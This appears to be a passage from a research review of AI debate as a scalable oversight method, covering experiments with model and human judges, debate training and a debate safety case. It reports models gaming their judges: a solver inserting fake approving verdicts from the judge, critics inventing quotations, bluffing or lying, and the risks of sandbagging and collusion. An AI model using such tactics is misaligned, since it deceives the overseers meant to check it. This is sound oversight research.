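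Discussion within a panel of model judges helped only when the panel was varied. Seven judges drawn from five models, with different personas, improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% by talking after the debate (*p* = .006), while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the judges in the varied panels differed in both model and persona, either could be the cause. Requiring copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong answer did (17.7%).

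### Arguments that play on biases

In all these experiments the debaters were trying to win, but nobody had told them to exploit particular weaknesses in the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a test of such exploitation, using debates about four detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: making an early piece of information dominate the argument, using logical fallacies, adding jargon, or adding length. They left the other side's speeches unchanged.

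Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (*p* = .002, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four techniques had an estimated effect of between 7 and 11 points in the same direction, but too few people saw any one of them for a significant result. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so typical jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for techniques that sway judges.

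The opponent could not respond to the manipulation because its speeches came from the original debate. A live opponent might have pointed out a fallacy, as debate is meant to allow. That could matter, because the 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper attributes this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, so two of the stories may have been harder than the other two. Overall, the judges did little better than chance. They had not read the stories and had no verified quotes, and without such evidence judges may decide a debate about hidden facts based on the debaters' style.

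### Agreement that looks like oversight

People can score well with a model's help without catching any of its mistakes. An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which did not involve debate, found that people who chatted with a model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without its help. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and suggest that people may have relied on their own answers when they knew them and deferred to the model when they didn't.

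Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. A model is right on 75% of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person takes the model's answer on every question they don't know, together they score 40% plus three quarters of the remaining 60%, or 85%, even though the person has not detected any of the model's errors on those questions. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. In 399 of the original conversations, on general-knowledge questions, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who ended up wrong (4.5 against 5.6 on average, *p* = .013), and those who asked nothing did best. This pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, where people had little knowledge of their own.

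Recchia and colleagues then tested a very short form of debate on 192 people. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and half also read one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who didn't read the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model, and those who did scored 73%, which was not significantly different from it. The arguments may have kept people from doing worse than the model, but they did not help people do better.

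In the main experiment, which involved no debate, GPT-4 answered 48 questions with 75% accuracy, and 106 people had about 20 minutes per question to check its answers online. They became more confident in its answers even when these were wrong. Many reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict the model, a habit that debate would have to overcome. An opponent in a debate would at least supply the contradiction, but a judge who already knows which answer a trusted model prefers may discount its opponent. Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate.

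### As the gap in ability widens

Supervision matters most when the model is far more capable than the judge, and the evidence on that case is mixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the general ability of judges and debaters in debates about questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' results stayed flat, as expected when both debaters are equally strong. Elasky and colleagues summarise the wider comparison of four games between a supervisor and a stronger model. At any given gap in ability, the supervisor succeeded most often in debate, but in every game its success fell as the other model grew stronger. The experiments also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other rather than collude.

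Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made the same judge more accurate. Their debaters could prove what the story said by quoting it, so being a better debater mostly meant choosing better quotes. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller improvement on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, and little difference when the judge could see everything.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B were probably too weak to follow the arguments. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged less accurately after debates between copies of itself than it did alone. Human judges don't fit this pattern easily, because they improved even though they presumably knew far less about the ten technologies than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

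### Which differences explain the results

Access to evidence best explains when debate helps. Judges gain the most, and most consistently, when they can't read the text but receive genuine quotations from it. They gain less when they have the same information as the debaters. The choice of baseline explains much of the remaining variation in results. In Kenton's experiments, debate always beat consultancy in which a coin toss decided the consultant's side, but it only sometimes beat the judge answering alone. One of Elasky's successes in mathematics disappears when the judge sees only the solution. The critic's advantage explains why some pairings of models gain and others don't, although nobody has yet tested this on people, or with a critic and judge from different model families.

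GPT-4 debaters did not help judges in 2023, but GPT-4-Turbo debaters did in 2024, probably because they were more skilled. Khan and colleagues selected the best of many GPT-4-Turbo drafts, while Michael and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had not brought out GPT-4's full ability. However, the two teams used different models, instructions and judges, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change.

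It is unclear why GPT-5.2 gained from the same debates that seem to have hurt Claude Sonnet 4, when both started at about 85%. It is also unclear whether people gain more than models because they judge arguments better or because they had more to learn. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the field needs a common framework for such comparisons, and that existing debate experiments don't carry over to other oversight methods.

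The most puzzling result is that longer debates did not help judges. In theory, each further reply lets a weak judge settle harder questions, but Kenton's judges did as well after one round as after three, and Elasky's did as well with one critique as with a full exchange. The questions may have been too short to need more replies, or the models may be unable to use a second reply well. Their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, which probably made them argue half-heartedly for wrong answers. Only training them to win debates would show how they use the extra rounds.

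## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Training puts far more pressure on a judge than a single debate does, because the model can learn what sways the judge. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may then fail. After training, the model will answer without an opponent, so the accuracy of its answers matters more than the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

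Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that training without an opponent can make a model's answers more convincing to the judge without making them more accurate. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered school mathematics problems in a format that left it no room to reason. It then judged its own answers and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. The false acceptance rate *a* rose from 0.65 to 0.91. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge became no more lenient.

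The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. Llama, Gemma and larger Qwen models all accepted more of them than before, and a panel of three model families that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55%. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the model's cut false acceptances from 72% to 1%. But this guarantees only that the judge's false acceptance rate stays below its error rate on the same problems, so it gives little protection when the judge can't solve them, which is the case debate is meant for.

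### The first trained debaters

Ansh Radhakrishnan tried to train debaters in 2023, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got the first positive result, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech and continued the debate from both against a copy of itself. It then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

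During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters (*p* < 10^−6). Consultants trained without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The debaters learned to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, much more reliably than the consultants' did.

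Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments from two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, were as useful as two-turn debates. The benefit came mostly from evidence on both sides, as in the experiments with untrained debaters. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

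### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. They used contest mathematics to train a model roughly as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon overtook it.

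One model played both sides, under different instructions:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If *r* is the share of votes for Alice, Alice's reward is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

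In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In a longer version of the debate, Alice also wrote a rebuttal. The researchers trained another model with true answers as the reward to find out how well a model could do. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% | Fell |
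| Judge reads the solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% | Held |
| A program compares Alice's answer with the true one | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate scored 74.7, compared with 72.6 for a model judge without debate and 77.3 for true answers, so it closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is only about two points, and it comes from four runs with debate and three without. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak was really higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

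Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. Without an opponent, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy took longer to peak but stayed near that level for the rest of training. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice.

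To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √( (*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*) )

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* is the number it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. If the model's wrong answers become more convincing and the judge accepts 24 of them instead of 6, the coefficient drops to 0.14. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without an opponent and stayed stable for much longer with one.

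### What the model learned without an opponent

The model trained without an opponent learned to fill its solutions with comments approving its own work, written as if by the judge or by Bob, who took no part. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

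In one example problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order, from 1 to 9, at various times of day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice assumed that letter 9 was always typed first after lunch. Each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, so she counted 2^7, or 128, orders. But letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. Alice's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws" and several imagined verdicts from the judge. The real judge repeated her argument and approved it.

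With a critic, Alice did not develop this habit but still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some of Bob's critiques were the kind that debate is meant to produce. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. Alice worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. Bob pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that at this limit an equation had only one real solution, while the problem required three. The judge checked this and ruled against Alice. In another debate, Alice was right, and the judge rejected an objection that Bob had made up.

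Changing the instructions had little effect on Bob. One version told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. Later Bob rarely conceded, because conceding loses the reward. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is acceptable. Users will see only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to attack it as hard as possible, like a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. In their view, Bob is even allowed to lie, as long as Alice's answers improve.

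### Why critiques had to be short

Bob's freedom to lie is harmless only while the judge can resist his lies. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour the longer text. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques over a set length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, though at 150 words Bob's critiques became more aggressive and used more bold text. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will usually teach the critic to hack the judge.

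The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. Bob has an advantage because Bob can tailor the critique to Alice's solution, while Alice has to prepare for every possible attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that different protocols or better rules for the judge might replace the limit, but nobody has yet shown that they would.

A separate test suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but improved slowly when the task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from, or Bob's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

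### An extra round for a weaker judge

Additional replies didn't help the standard judge here, just as they hadn't helped the judge in most of the experiments with untrained debaters. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. A critique slowed the decline in the quality of this judge's verdicts, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the model's accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the standard judge and a critique alone.

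This fits the theory, in which a weaker judge can settle the same question if the debate has more replies. In the debates themselves, though, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and Alice used capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read a rebuttal.

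Two simpler remedies failed. The researchers had the judge choose the better of two solutions, hoping a correct one would expose a wrong one, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. They also made Alice write in short numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### When the critic sways the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the judge became less reliable. The debaters in that experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and they debated solutions to contest problems that the model could mostly solve already. The main judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, debate training raised the proposer's accuracy more than training without an opponent did, but less than training on true answers did.

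In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke last and learned to exploit this. It first agreed with the solution, then used its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply, to declare the solution incorrect in strong, emotional language. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. A stronger judge, which was the same model as the debaters, also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

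The proposer kept improving even though it usually lost. This is possible because a judge's errors mainly slow learning rather than stop it, as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones, for example 20% of the time against 5%. The danger is that the critic keeps improving until nothing the proposer writes affects the result.

The results came from a single set of runs, and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than into the baseline's. So the results are better evidence of what a critic can learn than of how much debate helps.

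One way to make emotional language useless is to have the critic point to something that a separate program or model can check. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic learns to name one requirement that an answer probably violates, such as getting a particular fact right, and an outside validator decides whether the answer violates it. This method removes the debate over the whole answer, but it needs a validator that can reliably check each requirement.

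### Selection as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from a model's outputs. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 texts per question. A weaker open model then scored every exchange. They imitated a trained critic by favouring the critiques that left a solution with the lowest score, and a trained proposer by favouring the solutions that scored best even after those critiques.

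The strength of the selection depends on *n*, the number of random draws from which the best one wins. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best, the one in position *i* wins with probability

(*i*/*N*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the highest-scoring solution wins 18% of the time, and one of the top ten wins 89% of the time.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Critics and rebuttals also broadly helped on a set of visual puzzles, although selection by score alone had already raised accuracy there by about 20 points. On proofs in Lean, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the model think for longer worked better than debate.

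Selecting the critiques that succeeded most against the proposer gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary critic in any of the three areas, which casts doubt on the need to train the critic at all. Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their early tests, debate against a critic that never learned was no better than training without an opponent.

The two results may be compatible. Selection can only choose among texts the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas training can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every question, as with the imitation of the judge. A fixed critic might never learn to expose that habit. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in the main experiment, and its judge had no chance to reason. Its statistical method could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

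### A failure to learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the more elaborate prover–estimator protocol. The prover split a claim about a long story into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and a much stronger model checked the last subclaim. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its probability and *y* is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

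Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%. The prover hardly changed from the original model and often split a claim into subclaims that were barely related to the claim. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure.

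Their evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A prover that can't divide a claim sensibly gives the estimator nothing consistent to learn from, whatever the incentives are. Most of their training used the 1-billion-parameter model, and 120 iterations with the largest model took four days. The models also never got far enough to produce obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The study shows that prover–estimator debate is hard to get working with small models, not that a working debate breaks down under training.

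### Model size, task and judge

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Effect on answers | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Trained GPT-4-Turbo | Not tested | More accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | More accurate, then steady | Stable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | More accurate | Rejected more right answers |
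| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1B to 8B | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear learning | Not tested |

Model size explains only part of the failure in the last row, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did learn to debate in the first row. The Llama model had an easier job because it started from transcripts of people and GPT-4 debating and only had to defend an answer with quotes. Guan and Hou's models had to learn to divide arguments and estimate probabilities without examples.

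The two mathematics experiments disagree less than they seem to. In both, a critic with enough freedom learned to sway the judge with style instead of substance. Google DeepMind limited this by capping the word count, and used a judge closer in ability to the debaters. When it weakened the judge, Bob's bluffs began to work, as they had in the other experiment. The results still conflict on Alice's accuracy, which collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs but kept rising in the other experiment, perhaps because that experiment ended sooner.

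The problems also differed in how much room they left for improvement. Wells's team found no clear difference between debate and its alternatives when the judge was as strong as the debaters, and that judge could already recognise almost every correct solution. This matches Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors. DeepMind's problems were hard enough that both Alice and Bob could improve. No experiment has yet varied the judge, the length limit and the difficulty separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

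### The safety case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI published one for debate in 2025, by Buhl and colleagues, and described it as a sketch with large gaps. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and returns a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

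1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. When both play that well, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction *ε* of the time.
3. The error rate stays that low in use, because debate training continues.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim depends on how many wrong actions the agent takes between resets. If it takes 2,000 actions between resets and *ε* is 0.1%, about two of them will be wrong. That is tolerable if serious sabotage needs dozens of wrong actions, but not if one is enough or if errors can build up from one run to the next. The case therefore covers only low-stakes uses.

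The experiments bear mostly on the first claim. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other and found little further change after about 40% of training. This suggests that training had settled, but there might be stronger arguments that neither side had tried. The case also needs an assurance that the model isn't holding back during training to avoid having certain behaviour reinforced. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied this in small models and concluded that holding back could be a significant problem for debate.

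Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. In one early attempt, Alice revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The recovery is mildly encouraging, but an instruction is much easier to train away than an aim the model has learned, and the researchers describe this as a relatively mild test.

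The evidence on the second claim falls far short of what the case requires. The case counts any wrong answer as a failure, and even at its peak accuracy the debate-trained model got a quarter of new problems wrong. Most of those errors probably reflect limited ability, since a model trained on true answers got 23% wrong. But achieving a small *ε* requires a model that is capable enough as well as honest, or one that declines to answer when it isn't sure.

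The claim also assumes that the judge has no serious systematic errors, that no obfuscated argument can win, and that small errors in the judge's verdicts don't change the final answer. The experiments with unrestricted critics cast doubt on the first assumption. All the judges were models, so it is unknown whether training would find similar weaknesses in people, or in a model trained to predict their verdicts. The other two assumptions are almost untested, because the successful experiments used one or two replies and never divided an argument into parts.

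Nobody has tested the third claim either. Google DeepMind plans to stop using Bob after training, whereas in the safety case, debate keeps running on everything the agent does. Debate also works only while both sides try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they want to start debate training while a model is still unlikely to collude.

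### Questions without checkable answers

The largest gap is that every successful experiment used questions with known answers. Researchers chose these questions so they could measure whether the model was improving, but a developer who has the answers can train on them directly and doesn't need debate. Debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research. A persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to recognise in those tasks than in mathematics, where the judge can follow each step and sometimes work out the answer itself.

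Tests on mathematics may also understate what debate can do. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even when Bob found a real flaw, the answer could still be right by luck, so the judge sometimes had to solve the problem to be sure. On a task where the judge evaluates the reasoning, finding the flaw might be enough.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose to test such tasks by training small models with a small judge and using a much stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers. This experiment would be useful, but Zhou's results suggest it could mislead. Qwen3-14B, more than three times the size of the model in training, accepted 57% of that model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. If training produces errors that also fool the stronger model, the experiment would count them as progress.
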